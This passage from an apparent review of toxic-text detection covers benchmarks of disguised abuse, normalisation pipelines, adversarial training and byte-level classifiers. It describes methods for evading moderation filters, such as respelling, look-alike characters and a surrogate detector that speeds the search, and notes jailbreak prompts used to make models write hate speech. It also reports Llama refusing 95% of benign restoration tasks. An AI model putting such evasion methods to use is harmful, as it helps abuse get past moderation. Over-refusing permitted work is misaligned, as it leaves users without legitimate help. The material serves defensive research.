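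The naturalness check may have a similar effect on respelling. Annotators were told to treat it as a sign of unnatural text if the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning, which is what deliberate respelling does. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of the surviving examples contain respellings. In the raw collection, about 5% came from an attack that only changes characters and 19% from attacks that only replace words. The rest came from attacks that could do either, or from variants that the published counts combine. A good score on *TaeBench* is therefore not evidence that a detector can recognise respelled words.

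The researchers tested four existing filters on the altered texts. Llama Guard missed 77% of those based on Wikipedia comments, but it had already missed 44% of the toxic comments in the original dataset. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% of the altered texts and 24% of the original toxic comments. This difference doesn't show that alteration made the texts easier to detect, because the attacks started only from comments that the researchers' own detectors had caught. A miss rate on altered text is hard to interpret without the miss rate on the same texts before alteration.

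Some of the filters also did badly on harmless text. Zhu and colleagues reversed the attacks, making small changes to harmless texts so that a detector would flag them, and 4,193 of the altered texts passed the checks. NeMo Guardrails, a system that used GPT-3.5, missed only 9% of the altered toxic Wikipedia comments but flagged 60% of the altered harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged only 3% of those.

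### What training on TaeBench achieved

Zhu and colleagues then trained two detectors, DistilBERT and Detoxify, on ordinary comments plus different sets of altered text:

| Altered text added to training | DistilBERT: toxic texts missed | DistilBERT: harmless texts flagged | Detoxify: toxic texts missed | Detoxify: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 56.38% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
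| Unfiltered toxic examples | 16.55% | 76.31% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| *TaeBench* | 14.58% | 75.05% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
| *TaeBench* and harmless examples | 12.66% | 65.52% | 22.80% | 20.63% |
| The same, with harmless examples repeated for balance | 16.29% | 53.02% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

Training on altered text greatly reduced the miss rates, to as low as 12.66% for DistilBERT and 22.80% for Detoxify, and made little difference to how well either detector handled ordinary comments. But when the added examples were all toxic, both detectors flagged many more harmless altered texts, perhaps because they had learned to treat alteration itself as a sign of toxicity.

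Adding harmless examples, and repeating them until they balanced the toxic ones, mostly undid this. DistilBERT still flagged 53.02% of the harmless altered texts, slightly less than before any of this training, but it missed 16.29% of the toxic ones instead of 12.66%. This false-flag rate does not apply to ordinary comments, because the researchers had selected the harmless texts for having fooled a detector, and one of the detectors they used was a DistilBERT model. Even so, a detector that wrongly flags more than half of these texts has not learned to tell harmless alterations from toxic ones.

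Detoxify's much lower false-flag rates probably come from a test on tweets instead of Wikipedia comments. According to the table's heading, the harmless texts were Wikipedia comments, of which there were 1,575, but every figure in Detoxify's column matches a whole number of texts out of 126, the size of the tweet set. A fall to 3.97% would then mean that Detoxify flagged five tweets. In the earlier comparison of existing filters, Detoxify flagged 81% of the altered harmless Wikipedia comments and only 2% of the tweets, so its low rates here may not hold for Wikipedia comments.

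Filtering the toxic examples mattered little for training. Training on *TaeBench* instead of the same number of unfiltered examples lowered DistilBERT's miss rate by two points and raised Detoxify's slightly. The harmless examples made a much bigger difference. This test was easier than the one Bespalov and colleagues used, because the same 25 attacks supplied both the training and test examples and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the retrained detectors.

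### Text that language models write from scratch

Detectors may also have trouble with abuse that a language model writes without altering an existing text. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, prompted six models to write about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreak prompts. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, which people labelled as hateful or not. They tested eight detectors, including these three:

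| Detector | F1: all six models | F1: GPT-3.5 | F1: GPT-4 | F1: human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

The detectors generally did better on text from language models than on posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, so a test that used only machine-written text would overstate their performance. Shen and colleagues also conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer models, although TweetHate's performance hardly fell and much of Perspective's drop came from wrongly flagging harmless texts. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4.

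The researchers then altered 120 hateful texts that the detectors had caught. Changing characters alone got 78% past Perspective, the lowest rate of the three methods, but took fewer attempts than replacing words, which got up to 97% past. Having another language model paraphrase the texts got 82% past.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with some newer models. GPT-4 no longer wrote any hateful text in response to the same prompts, and neither did GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b. Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, wrote hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts. The study reused the same two jailbreak prompts, so the refusals don't show how the OpenAI models would respond to newer ones. GPT-5-mini labelled the texts, and its labels matched a person's on about 88% of 900 texts.

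The attack results mostly held up but were somewhat inflated. Becker and colleagues got nearly the same success rates on the original 120 texts. On a new random sample from the same collection, the rates were 6.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the original 120 passed OpenAI's filter unaltered, because Shen and colleagues used a lower threshold to select the texts than to judge the attacks. When Becker and colleagues read ten of the paraphrases that had been tested on Perspective, five no longer targeted the group that the original attacked.

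Newer benchmarks also depend less on spelling. Becker and colleagues mention SoftHateBench, which contains hostile arguments that stay within a platform's rules. A filter could decode every respelled word correctly and still fail such a test.

### Who else can use the programs

Shen and colleagues cite a real case of automated abuse, in which bots used GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a hateful message board, to publish 15,000 posts in a day. Their own experiments included an attacker who trains a local copy of a detector and tests alterations on the copy. This made the search for alterations that evade detection 13 to 21 times faster and reduced the number of suspicious attempts that the real detector would receive.

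Researchers have differed in what they release. Le and colleagues kept ANTHRO's full dictionary private and offered access case by case, while Ye and colleagues published both their dataset and their code. Hartvigsen and colleagues released their sentences, code and data. They acknowledge that people could use ALICE to spread hate speech, but argue that ignoring this possibility won't prevent it and that filters need such examples to improve.

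This argument is strongest for mined respellings, because the people who write abuse already know many of them and filters may not. A fixed list also becomes less useful to an attacker once developers train on it. A search program is riskier to release, since it can look for new weaknesses each time a developer updates the filter. It needs many scores, though, so a platform can hinder it by hiding scores and limiting repeated attempts. Neither measure stops someone from running a downloaded language model, which may write the abuse without any steering, as the results for Mistral 7B show.

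## Restoring the spelling before classification

A filter that misses "dezign" may not need retraining if another program first turns the word back into "design", a step developers call normalisation. This is easy when only one standard word fits, but when several do, the program has to guess, and a wrong guess can make a harmless message look abusive.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Most normalisers apply a series of small repairs in a fixed order. Take the invented message "Thе n3w d e z i g n is sooooo ramro", in which the "е" of "Thе" is Cyrillic and "ramro" is romanised Nepali for "good":

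| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace look-alike characters | The n3w d e z i g n is sooooo ramro |
| Join spaced-out letters | The n3w dezign is sooooo ramro |
| Shorten repeated letters | The n3w dezign is soo ramro |
| Turn digits back into letters | The new dezign is soo ramro |
| Match by sound or to known variants | The new design is so raamro |
| Convert romanised words to native script | The new design is so राम्रो |

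The classifier then scores the last line.

The first step needs a table of look-alikes. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines normal forms, but these treat a Cyrillic "е" and a Latin "e" as different letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), which tested disguises against a detector of machine-written text, found that one of these forms had no effect on look-alikes, so it added a table. Such a table can damage real Russian, because words such as "спасибо" contain several letters that look Latin. A program can avoid this by replacing letters only in words that mix scripts.

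The third step reduces repeated letters to two, because reducing them to one would turn "good" into "god". A later step then looks up results such as "soo". For digits, *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxic gaming chat, uses a short table that changes 3 to "e", 4 to "a", 5 to "s" and 7 to "t".

The order of the steps matters because a dictionary can't recognise "dezign" until an earlier step has joined its letters. The simplest repairs, such as replacing look-alike characters, stripping accents and removing invisible characters, add negligible overhead in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of machine-written text.

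### What fixed rules recover

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested rules of this kind on a Polish classifier with five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their canonicaliser (a program that puts text into one standard form) replaces look-alike characters, joins spaced letters, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone.

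Researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without the canonicaliser. The classifier's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

| Alteration | Macro F1 | Macro F1 after repair | Predictions changed | Predictions changed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
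| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The alterations lowered the classifier's score by about 9 points on average, and the canonicaliser recovered 6.9 of them. By design, it doesn't restore missing accents. The Polish word "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard) without its accent, so no simple rule can determine which word the writer meant. The classifier also performed well enough without accents.

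An attacker who adapts would probably do better than these figures suggest. Górski and colleagues wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them, and had trained the classifier on three of the six alterations. They acknowledge that this makes the test a partly closed loop. Because all 520 prompts were harmful, the test can't show how often the rules would cause harmless prompts to be flagged.

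*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, an earlier paper by Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta), tests a wider range of alterations on posts that beg for likes and shares. It lists ten kinds and gives two rules that reverse five of them. One rule removes a character that recurs between the letters of a word, as in "l-i-k-e". The other replaces look-alikes using a table that includes pairs of symbols, such as "/\\" for "A". The remaining kinds, as in "Plwase lime and sharr", have no fixed pattern to reverse.

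The researchers then altered every word of more than two letters in the test posts. The chance that their best classifier would rank a random offending post above a random acceptable one fell from 79% to 64%. The two rules brought it back up to 75%.

For the other five kinds, Bhalerao and colleagues designed word vectors that depend on spelling, so that "lkie" gets a vector close to that of "like". In the abstract, they report that the score of a classifier using these vectors fell only from 0.70 to 0.67 on altered posts, while that of a rival using ordinary vectors fell from 0.76 to 0.64. But only their classifier used the two rules in that comparison. With the rules, the rival scored 0.72 on altered posts, so a developer would have done better to add the rules and keep the ordinary vectors.

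### Using context to choose the word

Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words that are one letter away from "like", including "bike", "lime" and "Mike". Readers use the rest of the sentence to choose between such words, and a language model can do the same.

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents C2TU, a method for restoring Chinese words that have been disguised with homophones. It first builds a graph that links characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tones, and characters whose sounds merge in some dialects, such as "n" and "l". It then compares every stretch of a message with a list of toxic words in standard spelling. If each character in a stretch is linked to the corresponding character of a listed word, the stretch becomes a candidate for replacement with that word.

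Matching by sound finds most disguised forms of the listed words, but it also matches 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") with 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll"). To discard such matches, a language model compares the probability of the sentence as written, *P(X)*, with that of the sentence containing the listed word, *P(X′)*:

*difference* = log *P(X)* − log *P(X′)*

A negative difference means that the listed word fits better. For example, 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") is a common disguise for 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"). Suppose the model assigns "This film is rubbish" 20 times the probability of "This film is spicy chicken". The difference is log(1/20), or about −3.0, so the program restores "rubbish". If "We had spicy chicken for lunch" is 50 times as likely as the version with "rubbish", the difference is about +3.9 and the program keeps "spicy chicken". The program makes the replacement with the most negative difference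 first, then recalculates the others because their context has changed.

On ToxiCloakCN, the collection of artificial homophones, the filter made an enormous difference:

| Method | Disguised characters restored | Characters wrongly altered, as a share of all characters | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 77.8% | 18.74% | 9.7% |
| Matching, then BERT as filter | 54.5% | 0.29% | 83.0% |
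| Matching, then a larger language model | 64.1% | 0.18% | 90.4% |

C2TU with the larger model had an F1 score of 75.0 for restoring individual characters, compared with 9.7 for GPT-4o when the researchers simply asked it to correct the text. Exact matching may be too strict a test. In one case, C2TU restored a disguised "girl" as "woman", which counts as an error but would hardly mislead a classifier. Three people checked 200 of the restored sentences and judged 89% of them free of disguise.

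The test also favoured C2TU because its word list was a cleaned-up copy of the one used to choose which words to disguise. C2TU can't restore emoji, characters split into parts or words missing from its list. Ma and colleagues measured only restoration, so it is unclear how much a toxicity classifier would gain. The filter may also become less useful as a disguise spreads. They note that "spicy chicken" is now more common on social media than the word it stands for, and a model trained on such text may leave it unchanged.

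*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance video games, found that nearly 40% of toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo used some form of disguise. It suggests a simpler approach, converting posts to pinyin and looking for matches with known vulgar words before classification. Because matching alone has low precision, this step could flag a great many harmless posts without a filter for context.

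### Language models as restorers

Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, used language models instead of a lookup table to change look-alike characters back to the original letters. In the direct method, the model decides which characters to replace. In the indirect method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model fills in the blanks. The table below shows results for 700 real tweets with look-alikes. The last column is the average F1 score of four existing hate-speech classifiers.

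| Restored by | Similarity to human restoration | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Unidecode | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Nobody | 0.53 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o-mini's direct restorations were almost as useful to the classifiers as human ones. Unidecode, a standard conversion program, barely helped, probably because it converts letters by sound. It turns the Cyrillic "р", which looks like a Latin "p", into "r". Unidecode's output was closer to the human version than Llama's direct restorations, yet the classifiers did much better on Llama's. Overall similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether a program has repaired the words that matter for classification.

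Cooper and colleagues didn't test a look-alike table like Facebook's, although most of the look-alikes they collected were Cyrillic and a table could have handled them easily. They argue that fixed tables go out of date, because new look-alikes appeared in offensive tweets every year from 2009 to 2022. The indirect method avoids that problem but has trouble with words made entirely of look-alikes, which it turns into rows of blanks. Such words made up 172 of the 2,433 altered spellings in their collection, and would also escape a rule that checks only words with mixed scripts.

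The models' safety training sometimes interfered with the restoration. Both models put asterisks in some of the swear words they restored, which hides them from the classifier again. With one set of examples in the prompt, Llama refused to process 95% of the texts. High refusal rates typically occurred when the examples contained offensive language.

A small model trained only to restore words may avoid this problem. In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) trained ByT5, a Google model that processes text as bytes, to recover altered words one at a time. People recovered 63% of words with look-alike characters. ByT5 recovered 79% when trained on the same kinds of alteration, but only 22% when trained on phonetic respellings and typos.

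The researchers then used ByT5 to restore comments before Mistral 7B checked them for hateful, offensive or toxic content. On unaltered comments, Mistral ranked a random harmful comment above a random harmless one 80% of the time. This fell to 65% when half the words contained look-alikes, and restoring the comments with ByT5 raised it to 77%.

In this test, ByT5 processed only words that contained a character outside the basic English set. This saves time and leaves ordinary words alone, but ByT5 would never check "dezain", which contains only basic English letters. Even after training on phonetic respellings, ByT5 recovered only about 66% of them, the same as an ordinary spellchecker, while people recovered 72%. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, did best with 75.5%, but several other large models did worse than ByT5. Context helps in some cases. Given the surrounding paragraph, Llama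 2 13B recovered only about half of the words that it had failed to recover on their own.

### Romanised words

Romanised text often has no correct spelling to restore, so a normaliser has to choose one. In *LipiMix*, Sapkota, Giri and colleagues (2026) did this for Nepali. They collected 2.8 million YouTube and Facebook comments and built a dictionary that maps 92,762 spellings to 15,651 base forms, about six for each.

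A cleaning step first shortened repeated letters and replaced "x", which many Nepali writers use for the sound "chh". The program then gave each word a code based on its sound, much as ANTHRO does for English, so "huncha", "hunchha" and "hunachha", three spellings of "it will happen", all became HNCA. People checked each group of words with the same code, because different words such as "bal" and "bol" can share one. The most frequent and conventional spelling in each group became the base form.

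When a new message arrives, the program cleans it and replaces any listed variant with its base form. ByT5 then converts the result to Devanagari, the script normally used for Nepali. An optional last step puts English words back into Latin letters.

On 500 social media comments, 21.9% of the words in the output were wrong, compared with 60.9% for Google's transliteration tool. Without the cleaning rules and the dictionary, the error rate was 24.4%, so most of the advantage over Google came from the model and its training on informal text. But the dictionary had also supplied 66,370 respelled copies of the sentences for that training. For a model trained without those copies, the cleaning rules and the dictionary cut the error rate from 28.5% to 23.2%.

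More than one word in five contained an error, but only 6% of the characters were wrong, so many of the faulty words must have been nearly right, perhaps with one wrong vowel sign. A word list would still miss these words, but a classifier might recognise them. Sapkota and colleagues didn't test this, and they recommend human review wherever a moderation system uses the output.

### When the correction is wrong

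A digit table like the one for gaming chat would turn the "A55" in the phone name "Samsung Galaxy A55" into "ass". Protecting numbers doesn't prevent this, because "A55" mixes letters and digits just as leetspeak does. Spelling correction can also damage names, since a program whose vocabulary includes "like" but not "Mike" may change "Mike" to "like". Each link added to C2TU's graph to allow for dialects, such as the one between "n" and "l", helps restore what some speakers write but also creates more false candidates for the filter to reject.

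Choosing the right restoration is even harder when text mixes languages. The table for gaming chat would turn the Arabizi greeting "mar7aba" into "martaba" instead of "marhaba". The Nepali rule for "x" would turn "exam" into "echham" if the program failed to recognise the word as English. Even within romanised Nepali, "kala" can mean "art" or "black", and "bal" can mean "strength" or "hair".

A restorer can also damage text that was already spelled correctly. Poitras (2022), in *Phonetic normalization as a means to improve toxicity detection*, trained one network to convert words into phonetic spellings and another to convert those back into English. The networks processed every word, and in one polite message they changed "I think very highly of you" to "iye think very hilhey off you".

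On comments with missing letters, restoring the text lowered one classifier's accuracy from 88.05% to 67.88%. Retraining the classifier on restored text raised its accuracy to 88.53%, barely better than with no restoration. Obvious mistakes such as "hilhey" show a reviewer that the restoration went wrong, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would not.

Restoration that uses context also takes time. If C2TU finds ten separate candidates in a message and replaces them all, it has to make 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 comparisons. It is still faster than having a language model write out the whole corrected sentence, as the direct method of Cooper and colleagues does. A live chat could run fast rules on every message and use the language model only on suspicious ones, but a phonetic respelling in plain letters may not look suspicious.

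### Keeping the original text as well

A site that keeps both the original and the restored version of a message can score each one and flag the message if either scores high. This catches every toxic message that would be flagged from either version alone, but it also includes the false flags from both. If scoring either version alone would flag 5% of harmless messages, using both would flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how many of the same messages are wrongly flagged in both versions.

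Sending disagreements to a person, as in the Tamil-English study, is safer, but someone still has to judge each case. Ma and colleagues also want a person to check everything their method flags. A disguised insult scores low as written and high once restored, but so does a harmless "clean" that the program has changed to "troll". The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so the reviewer needs to see the original text. The original also preserves anything the writer added, such as the capitals in "democRATs", which a normaliser would remove.

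Giving a classifier two versions of a text is useful only if the second adds reliable information. Poitras combined the restored text with its phonetic transcription. On all five test sets, the classifier that had lost so much accuracy without retraining did worse with both than with either alone. Neither version was the original text, and both could contain the first network's mistakes. MESH, the Korean defence, kept the original text and added its sounds, and detection of altered text improved.

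*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalising the training text removed examples of disguise that the detector could have learned from, so its final version trains on raw text and normalises only new messages. This makes sense for rules that leave ordinary text almost unchanged, because the classifier still receives the kind of text it was trained on. But if a restorer rewrites half the words in a polite message, the classifier also needs to train on the restorer's output.

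## Training and designing classifiers that tolerate respelling

A program that restores "dezign" to "design" will sometimes pick the wrong word, so a developer can instead leave the message unchanged and build a classifier that tolerates respelling. The Korean defence MESH did this by adding the sounds of the text, and Aswal and Jaiswal did something similar for refusals by retraining a chatbot's late layers. The more common methods are training on altered text and designing a model that processes letters or bytes instead of subword tokens. Both help, but people keep inventing alterations the developer didn't plan for.

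### Training on altered copies

In adversarial training, a program copies some of the labelled messages and alters the spelling, and each copy keeps the label of its original. The developer trains the classifier on these copies together with the unaltered messages. Whenever the classifier gives a wrong score, the training procedure adjusts the classifier's weights a little, until altered and unaltered spellings get similar scores.

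The word-based classifier in the invented example gave "You are an idiiot" a score of 0.18 because it had no weight for "idiiot". If its training data now includes toxic messages with that spelling, it may learn a weight of 3.0 for it, which would raise the score to 0.82. "You are an idioot" would still score 0.18 because the classifier has no weight for "idioot".

Classifiers that use subword tokens can do better than this, but they also learn mainly the alterations in their training data. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, altered English comments in nine ways, such as repeating letters, swapping them or masking them with asterisks, and trained a separate BERT detector on each alteration. Each detector did well on the alteration it was trained on but worse on almost all the others, and no better than guessing on many of them.

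A BERT spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) generalised better. After training on messages with inserted characters, it came within 2.3 points of a fully trained filter on five similar alterations it had never seen, but fell 19.8 points short on look-alike characters. Its task may have been easier, because spam contains many other warning signs and Kang and colleagues kept only altered comments that had already fooled a detector.

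Some of the benefit of training on altered text may not depend on the type of alteration. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), a measure of models' sensitivity to character noise fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after training on character noise, and by the same amount after training on word noise. Heavier alteration doesn't necessarily make better training material. When Lee and colleagues trained HateBERT on Korean text at a single level of difficulty, the lightest level, with two rules per sentence, gave the best results overall.

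### A Russian guardrail and the wrong keyboard layout

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a guardrail for Russian and English that shows how narrow this learning can be. They trained a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on 464,092 texts, including about 38,700 copies they had altered in eight ways. They altered harmless texts as well as harmful ones, which helps prevent the rise in false flags that followed training on *TaeBench*'s toxic examples alone.

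One alteration imitates a common mistake, in which a Russian speaker forgets to switch the keyboard from English and types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" (hello). The researchers' training program turned five letters, including "х" and "б", into punctuation marks, but their test program left them unchanged. For "хлеб" (bread), the model trained on spellings like "[kt," but was tested on "хktб".

An early version of the guardrail missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in this way. The released version missed 12.5%, after the researchers made the training program match the test program and rebalanced the altered examples. They warn that the comparison was not controlled, because the two versions also differed in other ways. In a separate experiment on earlier versions, leaving the keyboard alteration out of training raised the miss rate on it from 35.7% to 62.6%, which also suggests that training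 on an alteration helps the guardrail catch it.

The researchers matched the training data to the test, but the test differed from real typing. On a standard Russian keyboard, all five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the 12.5% may not apply to people who really type in the wrong layout.

The table gives results for the released version on each alteration:

| Alteration | Used in training | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
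|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Romanised | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols in place of letters | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All small letters | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewrite | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| All eight together | – | 12.3% | 13.9% |

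The guardrail flagged 500 of the 3,599 altered harmless requests, or 13.9%. It had flagged 5.3% of the 450 original requests before they were altered, so alteration raised the rate by a factor of about 2.6. Oblakov and colleagues also report a rate of 1.6% for unaltered requests, but that figure comes from a larger collection.

Unfamiliar alterations were not always the hardest to catch. The guardrail missed little of the text in all lowercase or all capitals, although it had trained on neither. It did much worse on the informal rewrite, which presumably changes wording as well as spelling. The researchers trained it on 3,410 texts with phonetic respellings but did not test it on any such texts.

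Reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other. The version before the release missed 6.1% of harmful wrong-layout requests but flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. After the release, the researchers tried six more rounds of added data, and none improved both rates. One round cut false flags on wrong-layout requests from 26.2% to 22.2% but raised misses on altered harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%. The researchers also considered using labels from a model with 32 billion parameters, but in one test it flagged 82.7% of harmless wrong-layout requests, compared with 25.3% for the small model.

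A large guardrail can still be the better choice if speed doesn't matter. On the same altered requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 15% and flagged only 5% of the harmless ones. It took a median of 153 milliseconds per message, compared with 14 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test and used it during development, and they did not test attacks adapted to the released model.

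### Random noise in Polish

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, tested classifiers that had not trained on added noise. They gave each of 900 Polish texts between 1 and 20 random alterations, such as typos, missing accents, swapped letters and the errors that scanning software makes. The table gives macro F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe text:

| Model | Training data | Plain text | Noisy text |
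|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | PL-Guard | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT | PL-Guard and translated text | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | PL-Guard | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | PL-Guard and translated text | 0.938 | 0.814 |

HerBERT, a small Polish model of the BERT family, tolerated noise much better than Llama Guard. Larger models are evidently not always more robust, and a model pretrained on the language it classifies may handle mild noise without special training.

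Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that extra training data made HerBERT less robust but helped the larger models. Llama Guard's score on noisy text rose, but the gap between its scores on plain and noisy text widened from 10.7 to 12.4 points. A third model, based on a Polish version of Llama, scored 0.794 on noisy text with some of the extra data and 0.748 with all of it. The most robust version of HerBERT scored only 0.678 on a different test set translated into Polish, compared with 0.828 for the version trained on all the data.

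The noise was fairly mild. It made random changes to about 8% of the characters on average, in texts several hundred characters long, most of them chatbot answers, so a classifier still had plenty of unchanged context.

### Models that read characters or bytes

Another way to tolerate respelling is to build the classifier on bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Across the five tokenisers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, changing characters disturbed the token sequence about 6 to 10 times as much as changing words at the same noise level. Byte input avoids this problem. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte each, so "dezign" and "design" differ in one byte out of six.

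Perspective adopted this approach for ten languages in December 2021. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe its model, a type of transformer called a Charformer. A Charformer learns how to group bytes while it trains on the rest of its task:

1. It converts each byte into a vector and mixes in information from neighbouring bytes.
2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and pools the vectors in each block into one.
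3. It scores every block, and at each position converts the scores of the four blocks that cover it into weights that add up to 1.
4. It combines the four block vectors according to these weights.
5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to an ordinary transformer.

In symbols, the vector at position *i* after the fourth step is

*x̂ᵢ* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + *p*₄*x*₄

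where *x*₂, for example, is the vector of the two-byte block that covers position *i*, and *p*₂ is its weight. In "design", the "s" belongs to the blocks "s", "si", "des" and "desi". An ordinary tokeniser would have to choose one way of splitting the word, while the Charformer uses all four blocks at once. If someone types "dezign", the blocks that contain the "z" change, but "de", "gn" and "ign" stay the same.

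Lees and colleagues randomly replaced letters in English comments to test the model on altered text that people can still read. An "a" could become "4" or "@", and a vowel could also become an asterisk or disappear. They altered 0% to 50% of the letters. All the models got worse as the share rose, but the Charformer did better than the subword models at every level above zero.

After training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the Charformer regained its full score, ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 86.0% of the time. With the same training, a subword model, mT5-small, reached 84.5%, which was 1.5 points behind the Charformer and about two points below its own score on unaltered text. The test favoured both models because the same substitutions appeared in training and testing.

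The advantage was less consistent on mixed languages. The table gives the same ranking score for Hinglish and for two collections of code-mixed comments, one from Perspective's users and one from a public competition:

| Model | Hinglish | Mixed, from users | Mixed, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, pretrained on comments | 83.2% | 81.1% | 92.4% |
| mT5-small | 96.2% | 86.6% | 92.9% |
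| mT5-base | 96.7% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| Charformer, small | 95.4% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Charformer, large | 96.8% | 90.2% | 94.5% |

The large Charformer came first in every column, but it led mT5-base by only 0.1 points on Hinglish, and the small Charformer did worst on the public collection. Reading bytes therefore doesn't explain why most of these models did well on Hinglish. All of them had been trained on labelled Hinglish comments, and even the weakest beat the previous Perspective models on mixed text. Those earlier models each covered a single language and scored 71.6% on the users' comments.

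The main drawback of bytes is longer input. A transformer compares every position with every other, so a text of 1,000 bytes requires a million comparisons in each layer. Halving the length cuts this to 250,000. The problem is worse outside Latin script, since a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three.

The large Charformer took a median of about 200 milliseconds per comment in production, at 15 requests a second. The small one took 45 milliseconds in a load test, at 1,000 requests a second on a single specialised Google chip. Pretraining took three to four days on 64 newer chips of this kind. Lees and colleagues also saved some work because one model replaced several and they had no vocabularies to keep in sync.

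Byte-level models have not replaced subword models since then. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), they still consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and performance. A tokeniser with smaller pieces may be a compromise, because Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller units.

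Respelling can still fool a detector that reads characters. Kang and colleagues found that Perspective's accuracy fell from about 87% on ordinary comments to 65% on their altered ones, half of which were harmless. Its accuracy was 77% on comments with inserted symbols but only 61% on comments with missing letters.

### Repeating older tests after Perspective closes

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. Researchers will then be unable to check whether the 2017 alterations or ANTHRO's spellings still lower its scores. Exact repetition of earlier tests was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained its models without announcing it. Lees and colleagues offered their Charformer through Perspective, so outside researchers will also lose access to the best-documented example of a byte-level filter in daily use.

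Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 77 datasets containing 5.9 million texts. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored altered versions. Kang and colleagues used Perspective's scores to choose some of the words to alter, so anyone extending their dataset will need a different scorer because of the closure. A model that researchers can download and keep would avoid both problems.

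### Learning to undo noise

An earlier defence was to train a model to handle noisy text before training it to detect toxicity. For *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2020), Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos first built an attack that needs no access to the filter. They trained a simple word-based classifier on 1.8 million labelled comments and took the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity as their toxic lexicon. The top 100 include "idiot" and "rubbish".

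A program then altered each word from the lexicon in one of three ways, chosen at random. It scrambled the inner letters, replaced some letters with look-alikes, or substituted the nearest other word in a dictionary. It also copied harmless phrases from the comment to its end as distractors. Ten people rated 200 comments, with nobody seeing both versions of the same one, and the researchers found no significant difference in perceived toxicity between the original and altered versions.

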